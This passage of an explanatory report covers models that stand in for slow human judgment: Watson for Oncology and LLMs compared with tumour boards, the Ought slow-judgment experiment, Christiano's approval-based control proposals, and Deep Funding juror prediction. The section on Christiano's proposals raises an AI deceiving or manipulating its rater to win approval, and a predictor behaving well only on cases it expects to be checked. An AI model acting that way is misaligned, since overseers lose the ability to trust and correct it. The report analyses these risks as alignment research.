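Manipal supplied 638 of the 890 breast cancer patients, so its one-sided second review raises the agreement shown in the top row. The statistical evidence for a difference by stage is strong for breast and colorectal cancer and weak for the other two. The difference is reversed in lung cancer, and across all cancers combined it could be due to chance. Within the Manipal study, agreement was lower for stage I as well as stage IV, and for most groups of older patients. Advanced disease therefore only roughly predicts when Watson and a board will disagree.

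Tian and colleagues got a much lower figure at a hospital in Qingdao, China. Two senior physicians who didn't know what treatment the patients had received entered 235 stomach cancer cases into Watson, and the program agreed with the board on 54.5% of them. Agreement fell from 77% at stage I to 48% at stage IV, though only 13 patients were at stage I. The researchers had first excluded 63 other patients whose cases fell outside Watson's scope. That makes sense in a test of the program's advice, but a hospital relying on Watson would still have to treat those patients. Counting them as failures lowers agreement to 43%.

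### The right answer depends on the hospital

Wu and colleagues found 26 studies of Watson, in which agreement ranged from 23% to 96%. For breast cancer alone, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists agreement of 93% in India, 79% in China and 76% in Thailand. Doctors at one Danish hospital found that they agreed with the program in about 33% of cases and dropped the project.

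The Qingdao study shows that much of this disagreement comes from differences between American and Chinese practice. American doctors usually build chemotherapy for stomach cancer around 5-fluorouracil or capecitabine. Chinese doctors rely more on Japanese guidelines and often combine a related drug, S-1, with oxaliplatin. Of the 107 patients whose treatment differed from Watson's recommendations, 55 had received this combination, which was not among Watson's options. Including it would have raised agreement from 54.5% to 77.9%. Tian and colleagues cite evidence that the combination is about as safe and effective as the American equivalent, so these 55 disagreements probably harmed nobody.

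Cost and availability explain some of the remaining disagreements. Some newer drugs were too expensive for patients in Qingdao, or insurance didn't cover them, or the Chinese regulator hadn't approved them. In South Korea, researchers reported in 2017 that national insurance didn't cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. A board that rejects such a treatment is considering what the patient can get, not making a medical mistake.

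When a surrogate moves to another hospital, both the patients and the panel change. The patients may be older, poorer or sicker than those in the training cases. This difference is an example of distribution shift, and more varied training cases can help with it. But the New York doctors and the Qingdao board could read the same file and both be right to choose different drugs. In that situation, copying the New York doctors more accurately only makes the surrogate better at giving their answer, not the Qingdao board's.

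Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand partly retrained the program on local practice, which is the obvious fix. The manager of its Watson program told STAT that the doctors saw little point in it, because Watson was then recommending the treatments they had taught it.

### Language models and real boards

Researchers can ask a current language model for a treatment plan without first training it on a particular board's decisions. They typically give it a summary of the case and often the relevant guidelines. This removes one of Watson's problems, since adapting the model to another country can be as simple as giving it that country's guidelines.

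Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on the cases of 30 patients at a German university hospital who had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or colorectal cancer. They gave the model a structured summary of each case along with the guidelines, ran every case three times on different days and took the majority answer. That answer fully matched the German guidelines in 21 cases, or 70%. The tumour board's own recommendations also matched in 21.

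The model and the board each followed the guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases, but not the same 21, so the result is neither a tie nor 70% agreement between them. Both followed the guidelines in 17 cases, only the model did in four, only the board did in four, and neither did in five. They therefore both followed or both departed from the guidelines in 22 of 30 cases, or 73%. Chance alone would give 58%, since each followed the guidelines 70% of the time, and kappa is about 0.37. The model and the board had only a weak tendency to depart from the guidelines on the same patients.

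The model matched the guidelines for all ten stage I patients and for neither of the two at stage IV. It made a major error, such as getting the main type of treatment wrong, in only one case where the board had followed the guidelines completely. That is encouraging, but one in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 17%.

Agreement was lower in a study of 107 board decisions on cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026) reports that the models agreed with the board in roughly 60% to 70% of cases. The board chose chemotherapy in 77 of the 107, or 72%. If the study counted agreement by broad type of treatment, recommending chemotherapy for every patient would have matched the board's decisions at least as often as the models did.

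Both studies looked back at old cases. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026) describes a trial in live meetings, with 17 patients and two small models that the hospital could run on its own computers. The board made its decision before seeing the models' proposals. One model agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure in 16 of the 17 cases, and the other in 10. On the first choice of treatment, they agreed with the board in only 6 and 7 cases respectively. Larger models might well do better, although *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) tested 14 models, including leading general-purpose ones, on records of real board discussions, and the best scored 2.78 out of 5 for matching the board's conclusions.

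Konzmann and colleagues reviewed 31 earlier studies and found a similar pattern. Agreement reached about 94% for common cancers with clear guidelines and fell for rare tumours and borderline decisions. In one study of brain tumours, ChatGPT tended to recommend treatment when the case was unclear, including for frail patients whom specialists might only have monitored. Most of these studies used models such as GPT-4 that are well out of date, so current models would probably agree more often. But a better model won't fix the disagreements that sometimes arose because the doctors knew something missing from the summary, such as that the patient was frail or that the hospital lacked a piece of equipment.

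### From agreement to safety

If a surrogate agrees with a good tumour board 93% of the time, whether a hospital could safely use it in place of the board depends almost entirely on the other 7% of cases. Watson's recorded disagreements include both a choice between two similar chemotherapy combinations in Qingdao and a recommendation of bevacizumab for a man with severe bleeding. A concordance study counts each as one disagreement. A program that always chose a different but equivalent drug from the board's could therefore score far below one that disagreed with the board only when its recommendation would kill the patient.

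Only 4 of the 31 studies in Konzmann and colleagues' review systematically separated minor disagreements from clinically serious ones. Krollmann and colleagues made this distinction and found that 14 of their 90 individual model runs contained major deviations from the guidelines. Six of these runs would have led to too much treatment, six would have led to too little, and two gave no clear recommendation.

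The results also depend on who judges whether the model or the board was right. At Manipal, the board reviewed its own disagreements with Watson. In 14 of the 31 studies, the assessors knew whether they were reading the model's recommendation or the board's, and only 8 reported hiding it. It would be fairer to give both recommendations, unlabelled, to specialists from outside the hospital. They would still need to know which drugs the hospital can get and what the patient can afford, or they would mark down the board for taking those limits into account.

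Defenders of these systems reply that the board isn't always right. In the head and neck trial, for example, one of the models flagged a follow-up examination that hadn't been done, and the board changed its recommendation. Wu and colleagues describe a French program, OncoDoc2, built from breast cancer guidelines. After one hospital group introduced it, the share of decisions that followed the guidelines rose from 79% to over 93%. A Dutch company that was helping to bring Watson to hospitals told STAT that it didn't much care about agreement and wanted to know whether the system would challenge doctors' thinking.

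This is a good argument for showing a board a second opinion, but a weaker one for replacing the board, because in both examples the doctors could reject a bad suggestion. Departing from a guideline is also often right. Wu and colleagues report that when boards departed from the recommendations of another guideline-based program, their reasons included other illnesses, unusual tumours and places in clinical trials. And if the board's mistakes can explain its disagreements with a program, then agreement with the board is weaker evidence of safety than the concordance studies assume.

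Measuring patient outcomes would avoid this problem, but hardly any studies have done so. Tian and colleagues did, and found that patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for an average of 30.0 months, against 16.4 months for the others. After adjustment for stage and two tumour features, the death rate in the matched group was still about 63% lower.

This result is weaker support for Watson than it appears, because every patient in the study received the treatment the board had chosen. The study compared patients on whom Watson and the board agreed with patients on whom they disagreed, and the second group may simply have been harder to treat. Six of them, for example, were taking apatinib, a drug for people whose cancer has progressed despite two earlier treatments. Nobody knows how the second group would have done on the treatments Watson recommended. The one study in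 Konzmann and colleagues' review that compared survival has a similar weakness, since the model tended to select early-stage cases, which have better survival anyway. Krollmann and colleagues did not measure patient outcomes.

A randomised trial would be the proper test, and it would matter most at a hospital with no tumour board. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia had no cancer specialists when STAT reported on it, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Its patients would otherwise have been treated by a generalist with little or no cancer training, so even a mediocre copy of a New York specialist may have been an improvement. But the high rate of agreement doesn't show whether the advice was good, because the doctors had no expert opinion of their own to compare it with. If Watson had made a recommendation like the one for the bleeding man, the doctors who needed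 to catch it would have been people told to rely on the program because they didn't know cancer medicine.

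## Predicting slow judgments from fast ones: the Oxford and Ought experiment

Watson for Oncology learned from a few hundred cases per cancer, which is very little data for machine learning, even though producing it takes doctors a lot of work. Harder questions can require far more work per training example. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied how machine learning could help people deliberate, gives the example of a judgment that takes five hours of research and discussion, so each label in the training set also takes five hours.

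In 2018 Evans and colleagues, at Oxford University and Ought, tested whether many quick guesses (fast judgments) and a few careful answers (slow judgments) could together train a model to predict the slow ones. A person could make 600 guesses of 30 seconds each in five hours. In one of their examples, a student choosing a video lecture can tell in 30 seconds that it is inaudible or off-topic, but not that it is full of factual errors. A model that learned when to rely on the quick guess would need slow judgments mainly for the other cases.

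Training on the fast judgments alone would cost even less. Evans argued in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, slides for a 2017 workshop, that this might work well at first, because easily collected signals such as quick ratings or advertising revenue correlate with what people think on reflection. But a system that optimises such a signal will eventually move away from what people would want if they thought about it.

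### Two tasks and three time limits

The trusted decision-maker in this experiment was one person with more time to think. For each question, the same person gave a fast, a medium and a slow answer, each a probability that a statement was true.

In the Fermi task, people judged back-of-the-envelope comparisons, such as whether the driving distance between London and Amsterdam is less than 371 miles, or whether the population of Moscow multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1.45 is less than 15 million. They could not look anything up. In the Politifact task, they judged claims by American politicians and journalists and could use a search engine. Professional fact-checkers' verdicts counted as the truth.

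| | Fermi | Politifact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the fast answer | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Further time for the medium answer | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Further time for the slow answer | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |

A third of the judgments were slow, so each Fermi question had about 2.6 slow answers on average and each political claim about 1.5. Even the slow answers took at most four minutes in one task and eight in the other.

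The researchers set aside some of the slow answers as a test and scored each model by its mean squared error on them:

error = (1/|T|) · Σ [h(q,u) − ĥ(q,u)]²

Here T is the set of test cases, h(q,u) is the slow answer that person u gave to question q, and ĥ(q,u) is the model's prediction of it. A model that predicts 80% when the person answers 60% has an error of 0.04 on that case.

Everyone who gave a slow answer had also given a fast one, so Evans and colleagues simulated a shortage of slow answers by hiding most of them during training. They hid 90% of the slow answers in the "light" setting and 97% in the "heavy" setting, along with many of the medium ones.

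### What the models achieved

The models included two standard methods for recommending films, which predict a person's rating from the ratings of similar people. Nearest neighbours finds the most similar people directly, while matrix factorisation compresses the table of ratings into a few underlying patterns. A neural network learned a profile of each person and each question. Hierarchical regression was simpler. It pooled everyone's answers to a question, ignoring who gave them, and estimated how answers shift with more time.

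| Mean squared error | Fermi, all slow answers | Fermi, 90% hidden | Fermi, 97% hidden | Politifact, all slow answers | Politifact, 97% hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
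| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| The truth, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| The truth, adjusted for how people answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

On the Fermi questions, the best method cut the error from 0.138 to 0.098 when it had all the slow answers. With 97% of them hidden, the best error was 0.112, which is still about two-thirds of the improvement. That looks promising for anyone who can collect only a few slow judgments. The gains on the political claims were much smaller, at 10% with all the slow answers and 7% with most of them hidden.

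The winning method didn't use the wording of the questions, so it had no basis for predicting judgments about a question until somebody had answered it. A grants committee with 9,900 unread applications would still have to pay people to skim every one.

The pilot study gives some further support for mixing fast and slow judgments. Evans held the total amount of human time fixed and compared spending it mostly on the quickest answers with spending some of it on a fair number of slower ones. The models did better with the mixture, but in the pilot they were predicting the correct answer or the fact-checkers' verdict instead of each person's own slow answer.

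### Why knowing the truth did worse than guessing

On the Fermi questions, as on the political claims, a model that always gave the correct answer predicted people's judgments worse than a constant guess of 50%, because people hedge. If a statement is true and somebody gives it 70%, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.09, while a prediction of 50% has an error of 0.04. The confident prediction is closer only when the person puts more than 75% on the right answer. When the person is certain and wrong, the confident prediction has an error of 1, compared with 0.25 for the 50% guess.

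The squared error between a person's answer and the truth is the same whichever one is treated as the prediction. So 0.216 also measures how accurate the slow Fermi answers were, and 0.242 does the same for the political claims. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. By this measure, people who had several minutes to do research did only slightly better than that.

Squared error penalizes overconfidence heavily, which partly explains this. In the pilot, accuracy on the political claims rose from 56% for the quickest judgments to 65% for the slowest, but squared error tended to get worse because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy. Still, the value of predicting slow judgments depends on whether they are clearly better than fast ones, and it isn't obvious that they were for the political claims.

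Adjusting the correct answers for how people usually answer reduced the error on the Fermi questions to 0.111. Hierarchical regression had a lower error (0.098) without using the correct answers, probably because other people's answers also show which questions are confusing.

### Why the data fell short

Evans and colleagues blamed most of the disappointing results on their dataset, in which the fast and slow answers were too similar. The Moscow question shows a likely reason. The city has more than 10 million people and the angle is plainly more than two degrees, so one step settles the question and another three minutes add nothing. This similarity also weakens the most encouraging result in the table. If fast answers are close to slow ones, a model loses little when the slow ones are hidden, so the same method may fail on questions where reflection changes people's minds.

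The models also couldn't learn much about individuals, partly because the typical person answered only five questions. Film recommendations work because some people reliably like horror and others don't. In this experiment, the researchers ranked people by their accuracy on half of their answers and then checked the other half, and they couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally good. The answers also carried little information, since people put 95% to 100% on easy questions and 50% to 55% on hard ones. This probably explains why the neural network, which was designed to build a profile of each person, barely beat a constant guess of 50%.

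Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for a model to learn from the wording which questions people find hard. The researchers tried language models, but those available at the time were difficult to train on so little text without overfitting.

Paid workers could answer 50% to everything or look up the Fermi answers, and the researchers couldn't find a payment scheme that discouraged both, so they used volunteers for the main experiment. They also started a third task, in which participants judged how useful machine-learning papers were for their own research. This task was closer to what a grants panel does, because no fact-checker could supply the right answer, but too few volunteers took part.

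For a future attempt, the researchers recommended choosing tasks where each extra bit of work improves the answer a little, and collecting more answers from each person and richer answers, such as written reviews. They also suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast judgments. The 2018 experiment is weak evidence either way about whether the idea works.

### What newer language models change

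Current language models largely remove the third problem because they can often give the correct answer to a question nobody has answered before. The adjusted-truth row suggests that the correct answer would have been enough for an error of about 0.11, without collecting anyone's quick guesses on that question.

Models can also predict some of the mistakes people make. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and models short fill-in-the-blank problems about everyday situations and found that both tended to get the same items wrong. For 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, a fairly small model, Gemma 4 12B, matched individual participants as closely as the participants matched one another.

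Predicting what a particular person will say is much harder. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) gave a language model people's answers to hundreds of questions and asked it to answer others as each person would. The results seemed encouraging. These "digital twins" were 71.7% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own earlier answers.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then tested such twins on 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and added the comparison needed to interpret such a figure. They scored accuracy by how far a twin's answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale.

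| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving GPT-4.1 hundreds of a person's answers raised its accuracy by 0.014 over giving it no information about the person. The answers helped more with ranking people against one another, but the correlation was still low, at 0.20. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but better general ability did not obviously help. The highest correlation in any set-up was 0.23, also from GPT-4.1.

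The twins' answers also varied less than those of the real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On questions with right answers, the twins tended to get everything right, even though people don't. The confident truth-teller in the 2018 table makes the same mistake, which may get worse as models improve unless somebody corrects for how often people are wrong.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in GPT-4 and three smaller models, all now old. The models read a person's social-media posts and filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The posts did not consistently improve their predictions, and the models did best for people near the middle of the scale. A model can therefore have a low average error simply because most people are fairly average, much as always answering 50% looks respectable on Fermi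 questions.

Predicting each member accurately may matter less when the target is a panel, because a group's decision averages out some of its members' quirks. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer to a question estimated the human average about as accurately as the answers of ten real people would. However, these people answered the surveys alone, whereas a committee argues before it decides, and one member with a good objection can change everyone else's mind.

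Newer models also don't make slow judgments easier to collect. People in these studies answered survey questions and short puzzles, so the results provide little evidence about judgments that take hours. Someone still has to spend five hours on each spot check to test how well a model predicts five-hour judgments.

### Acting as a person would approve

Evans and colleagues were interested in saving money, but they were also following proposals by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, for controlling AI systems that might eventually become more capable than the people in charge of them. All the proposals rely on a model that predicts careful human judgment.

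In the simplest one, the system estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In his slides, Evans uses the example of five days of thought per action. The rating can reflect safety and long-term effects as well as progress on the task, so nobody has to write down a complete goal in advance.

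A system that tries to earn high ratings in the future has a reason to deceive or manipulate the person who gives them. Christiano's design instead evaluates a plan by how the person would judge it now. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 essay by Steven Byrnes, offers an analogy. Someone who takes pride in being honest and greatly admires an honest friend won't usually trick the friend into approving, even though the trick might work, because they imagine the friend already disapproving of it.

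Byrnes doubts that the proposal can work without a very good surrogate. An AI system might evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far more than anyone could hire people to read, so a surrogate trained to imitate the supervisor has to rate them. The surrogate will sometimes be wrong, and because the system picks the plan with the highest predicted rating, it will tend to find plans that the surrogate overrates. Plans may also involve ideas the supervisor has never heard of, and even an accurate copy of the supervisor's judgment is useless for rating those.

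Christiano thought the supervisor could improve along with the system, so that the person and their tools stay slightly ahead of it. He also thought mistakes would be fairly harmless, because a system that misjudges what its supervisor wants will more often be useless than hostile, and can ask when it is unsure. Byrnes rejects Christiano's method for improving the supervisor but still thinks the idea of approval may be worth saving. He says he doesn't know whether his own analogy leads to a solution.

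### Consulting the person at random

If the imitation of the supervisor can drift, an obvious remedy is to check it against the real supervisor. Christiano described a way to do this in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital. Whenever the system wants feedback on a decision, it asks a person with a very small probability, say 0.001%. Whether or not it asks, it predicts what the person would say if asked and acts on the prediction. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $50,000 grant for Christiano to study the idea, according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*.

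A system that makes a million decisions a day would consult a person on about ten of them. That person could spend most of an hour on each, instead of a fraction of a second on each of the million. The answer can arrive long after the system has acted, because its main use is to train and test the predictor. Christiano points out that a group could fill this role, and suggests a whole democracy as an extreme case. Deep Funding, a later scheme for dividing money among software projects, also asks a jury to judge a random sample of its decisions.

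For the copying step to work, the predictor must have no way to predict how the coin will land, or it could behave well on only the cases that somebody will look at. It must also predict well on the cases the coin skips, which are nearly all of them. If one of the million decisions each day is of an unusual and dangerous kind, a person would see such a case about once in 270 years at those odds.

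Christiano answers that a capable predictor doesn't need an example of every mistake. Somebody who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can work out that a plan to drop them is unwelcome. A weak predictor would need to consult people much more often, though many similar systems could share what it learned. An institution could also raise the odds of consulting the panel in high-stakes cases, but this would take more of the panel's time.

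He also proposed a fair test of whether the surrogate is good enough. People would record the circumstances of a decision, deliberate on it at length, and then check whether the AI or a person deciding on the spot had come closer to their conclusion. If people would otherwise make the decision in a rush, the AI only has to do better than the hurried person. The 2018 dataset suited this comparison because it recorded the same person's fast and slow answers to each question.

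### Iterated distillation and amplification

The first two proposals cannot get better judgment out of the supervisor than the supervisor already has. Christiano's third is a way to build a wiser one. Ajeya Cotra summarised it in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), using the example of a personal assistant:

1. Train a model to imitate how a person does the job.
2. Give the person many copies of the model. One copy might schedule meetings while another works on the budget, and the person puts the results together. This is amplification.
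3. Train a new, faster model to produce directly what the person and the copies produced together. This is distillation.
4. Give the person copies of the new model, and repeat.

The procedure resembles AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. A neural network suggested moves, a slow search used those suggestions to find better moves, and the network then learned to predict the result of the search. But Go's rules determine who wins, whereas in Christiano's scheme the only standard of success is how the person chooses to divide up questions and combine the answers.

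If the person can consult two copies each time, then after ten rounds the model in principle imitates a team of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 people. Each round adds one layer to the team, so nobody ever assembles the whole team.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried this on five small computing problems. One was to find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle is applied up to 64 times. To answer for 20 shuffles, the "expert" asks one copy of the model where the item is after 10, and another where an item starting there would be after 10 more. The model first learned the short cases, then used them to learn longer ones. It solved all five problems, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on correct answers.

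This experiment contained a surrogate much like the others in this report. To save the expert's time, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict how the expert would split questions and combine answers, and used it to generate most of the training data. This surrogate needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples, depending on the problem, while learning the tasks directly took tens of millions. Copying how an expert organises a problem may be much easier than copying the solution. But the main model's answers kept changing, so the surrogate's input distribution kept shifting and the researchers had to keep retraining it.

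The "expert" was also a short computer program. They acknowledge that the experiment gives no evidence about whether people can break real problems into useful pieces or whether a model can learn how they do it. They argue that splitting a problem doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one, the next model still has something better to learn from, and human organisations often do better than that.

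Organisations have another weakness. A clerk can check a sum correctly without knowing whether it belongs to a hospital's budget or a fraud. Critics of the scheme argue that it could fail in a similar way, because many parts with good aims, each handling only a small question, could form a system with bad aims. Christiano accepts that good parts don't guarantee a good system, but argues that bad aims come from particular kinds of optimisation, which the designers can try to keep out at every step. He says experiments on simple tasks should show whether this works.

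In Cotra's view, the copying step must produce a model that behaves as the person would have, without gaining new aims or losing anything important that the person values. Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that a model will meet this demanding standard. In the 2018 experiment, the model that knew every answer was the worst imitator. Christiano didn't expect perfect copies, but he hoped the amplified supervisor could inspect each new model closely enough to catch dangerous errors before that model helped train the next one.

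## Deep Funding: paying models to predict an expert jury

In Christiano's scheme for consulting a person at random, whoever builds the AI system also builds the predictor. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a similar scheme in which anyone can make predictions and earn money for correct ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explains in *From Prediction Markets to Information Finance* (2024) how this would work for a community that trusts a slow process, such as a vote or a jury, but can't run it often.

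Whenever a decision comes up, the community opens a prediction market on what the process would decide. Traders might buy and sell a token that pays $1 if the answer is yes, so a price of 80 cents means they think a yes is about 80% likely. In Buterin's example, the community acts on the market's answer 99.99% of the time without running the process. In the other 0.01% of cases, it runs the process and pays the traders according to the result. It could choose those cases at random, choose the markets with the most trading, or do some of each. Traders who predict the process badly lose money to those who predict it well, so prices should come to resemble its decisions.

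Running the process so rarely keeps the scheme cheap, but it also weakens the traders' incentive. Suppose a token costs 60 cents, and a trader who has studied the case thinks the panel would say yes with 80% probability. If the panel decides the case, the trader makes 20 cents per token on average. Under one of Buterin's options, everybody gets their money back when the panel doesn't decide, so the average profit across all cases is only 0.002 cents per token. To earn $10 for an hour's work, the trader would have to tie up $300,000.

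His other option is to settle those cases as yes or no, whichever the average price was closer to. Traders then get paid every time, but almost always for predicting one another's trades.

Subsidies can help with this, and Buterin expects AI to help more, because a program can study a case for much less than an expert charges. He thinks that even a market with $10 of trading could then produce fairly good information, and that DAOs could use such markets instead of holding most of their votes.

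### Distilled human judgement

In February 2025 Buterin described a related method, distilled human judgement, that doesn't need a market. Suppose the grants committee with 10,000 applications keeps its 100 decisions secret and invites anybody to submit predictions for all 10,000. Entrants don't know which applications the committee has read, so they have to predict every one carefully. The committee then finds the blend of entries that best fits its 100 decisions and uses it for the other 9,900.

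Entrants split the prize according to their entries' shares of the blend, so an entry that makes up 30% of the blend earns 30% of the prize. An entry can earn money without being the most accurate, as long as it corrects mistakes the others make. A near-copy of the leading entry adds almost nothing to the fit.

Buterin prefers competing models to one official AI. Whoever runs an official model can change how it decides, and applicants can study it for weaknesses. In an open contest, anyone who notices a bias in the leading entry can submit a better model without asking permission, and the jury's hidden answers determine how much weight it gets. This protects applicants from a bad model, but the winning entries will still copy the jury's biases.

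A group of Ethereum supporters was already trying the method in an experiment called Deep Funding. Ethereum depends on a lot of free software, such as the programs that run the network and the compilers that translate programmers' code for it. These projects in turn use thousands of smaller ones, called dependencies. The organisers drew up a graph of 34 core projects and their dependencies, about 4,300 code repositories in all. Buterin committed more than $170,000 to divide among them, and the organisers offered the model builders another $30,000.

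The organisers showed jurors two projects at a time and asked which was more valuable and how many times more, because no juror could sensibly say what percentage of the credit for Ethereum belongs to each of 34 projects. Entrants had to supply weights for the whole graph, with the weights at each branch adding up to 1.

If a juror says that project B is worth r times as much as project A, and an entry gives them weights xB and xA, then the entry's penalty is

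(log xB − log xA − log r)²

and its score is the sum of these penalties over all the jurors' answers. Lower scores are better. Suppose an entry gives A a weight of 0.10 and B a weight of 0.20, while the juror says B is worth five times as much. The entry's ratio is 2, so the penalty is (ln 2 − ln 5)² = (0.69 − 1.61)², or about 0.84. If the juror had said "twice as much", there would be no penalty.

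The rule uses logarithms, so it treats a ratio that is too high by a factor of 2 the same as one that is too low by a factor of 2. If one juror says B is worth five times as much as A and another says A is worth twice as much as B, the best-scoring ratio of B to A is the geometric mean of 5 and ½, about 1.6.

The deadline for the first contest was 30 June 2025. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the contest's forum thread, required entrants to explain their methods to qualify for a share of the prize. One entrant, asked to estimate how much of a project's value was its own work, looked at how often jurors had preferred the project to its dependencies. The same entrant created extra training data by assuming that if jurors ranked A above B and B above C, they would rank A above C. This is a reasonable way to enlarge a small dataset, but it multiplies errors if the original comparisons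 are unreliable.

### How well the jurors agreed

The organisers collected 611 comparisons from 51 jurors between December 2024 and March 2025. Few pairs of projects came up more than once, but those that came up exactly twice show how often two jurors picked the same project.

| | Core projects | Dependencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jurors | 30 | 21 |
| Comparisons | 402 | 209 |
| Projects compared | 35 | 144 |
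| Pairs judged exactly twice | 60 | 28 |
| Both jurors picked the same project | 63% | 89% |
| Median time per comparison | 2.8 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

Two jurors tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Kappa is therefore about 0.27 for the core projects and 0.79 for the dependencies. With only 60 pairs, the true rate of agreement on core projects could be anywhere from about 51% to 74%, so the data barely rule out coin-tossing. (Any model that tries to predict the jurors is up against the same disagreement.)

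The two columns differ because the dependencies include both vital libraries and minor scripting tools, which most programmers can tell apart, while the core projects are all important and so harder to choose between. The jurors agreed least on the comparisons between core projects, which also affect the most money because they determine how it splits at the top of the graph.

The organisers had argued about how long a juror should spend on each pair, with suggestions ranging from five seconds to ten minutes. When two jurors judged the same pair of core projects, the slower one rarely gave a very different answer, and any differences looked random. For dependencies, the slower juror usually gave a smaller ratio but seldom picked a different project.

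Some people involved took this as a reason to ask for more and faster judgments, but the evidence for that is thin. The times are measured from one vote to the next, so they include typing and breaks. Nobody knows the right answers either, so the data can show whether slower answers were different but not whether they were better. The Oxford and Ought experiment had a similar problem when its fast and slow answers turned out too alike.

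Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jury's voting app, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that in a slightly larger set of about 650 comparisons, jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project was more valuable. The median answer was that one project was worth five times the other. But when he fitted a single set of weights to all the answers, the median ratio between projects was only 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated differences about threefold.

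Disagreement could produce most of that gap without any exaggeration. If two jurors disagree 40% of the time, roughly 72% of jurors favour one project in a typical pair and 28% favour the other. If every juror sincerely believes their preferred project is ahead by a factor of five, the best-fitting ratio under the squared rule is 5 raised to the power 0.72 − 0.28, or about 2. A fitted ratio of 1.8 may therefore mean that jurors exaggerate, or that they hold strong and conflicting views. Better training might stop jurors exaggerating, but it wouldn't necessarily make people with different ideas about Ethereum agree.

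One juror said that Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, was worth 999 times as much as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the fitting, Solidity ended up with about 25% of all the money. That one answer can't account for the whole 25%, because Solidity would have received a good share anyway, but the scoring rule does give extreme answers a lot of influence. If a set of weights makes Solidity worth twice as much as Remix, a juror who says "5 times" adds 0.84 to the penalty, while a juror who says "999 times" adds about 39. The fitting will therefore reduce that one large error even if this adds many small errors elsewhere.

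The usual remedy is the Huber loss, which squares small errors but penalizes large ones only linearly. With a threshold of 1, the same answer would add about 11. That helps, but it doesn't establish whether the juror meant to give Solidity a quarter of the money. The app gave jurors no way to see the effect of their answers.

### Predicting Gitcoin's donors

Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source software, held a related contest in the spring of 2025. Most of its rounds use quadratic funding, in which the public donates to projects and a matching pool tops up the donations, favouring projects with many supporters. Model builders had 36 hours, between the end of applications and the start of donations, to predict how Gitcoin's 23rd round, GG23, would divide $1.5 million.

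Devansh Mehta, who helps run Deep Funding, reports the results of the 11 valid entries in *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*. The best, from the data scientist David Gasquez, had a root mean squared error of 0.016, and the next two had 0.0173 and 0.018. Random guessing would have scored about 0.04, and the worst entry scored 0.034. If the errors are in shares of the whole $1.5 million, the winner's typical error was about $24,000 per project.

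The leading models relied on how many donors a project had attracted before, how much each had given, and how people talked about the project online. A model with that information should easily beat random guessing. Comparing the models with a simple rule, such as giving returning projects the same share as last time, would be more informative, but the retrospective doesn't include such a comparison.

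This contest was a better test than Deep Funding in one respect, because the real round took place and provided the correct answer for every project. But the target was popularity with donors, and experts might divide the money quite differently.

Mehta suggests using such models to protect future rounds from sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many donors to draw more matching money. If a project receives far more than the models predicted, the organisers could investigate or even pay out the predicted amounts instead, which might deter attackers who knew about it.

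He also argues that a model's errors can be useful. A project that is popular but ineffective may do well in the vote and badly in the winning model, and the organisers could then prefer the model's result. This argument doesn't work for the contest's models, because they were trained to predict donations, mostly from earlier donations and online enthusiasm, and so can't detect that a popular project is ineffective. A surprising result might mean that a project cheated, or only that it had a good year. Choosing between several lists also gives the organisers more power to favour their friends, and Mehta accepts that nobody has yet designed a rule to prevent this.

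### From contest to market

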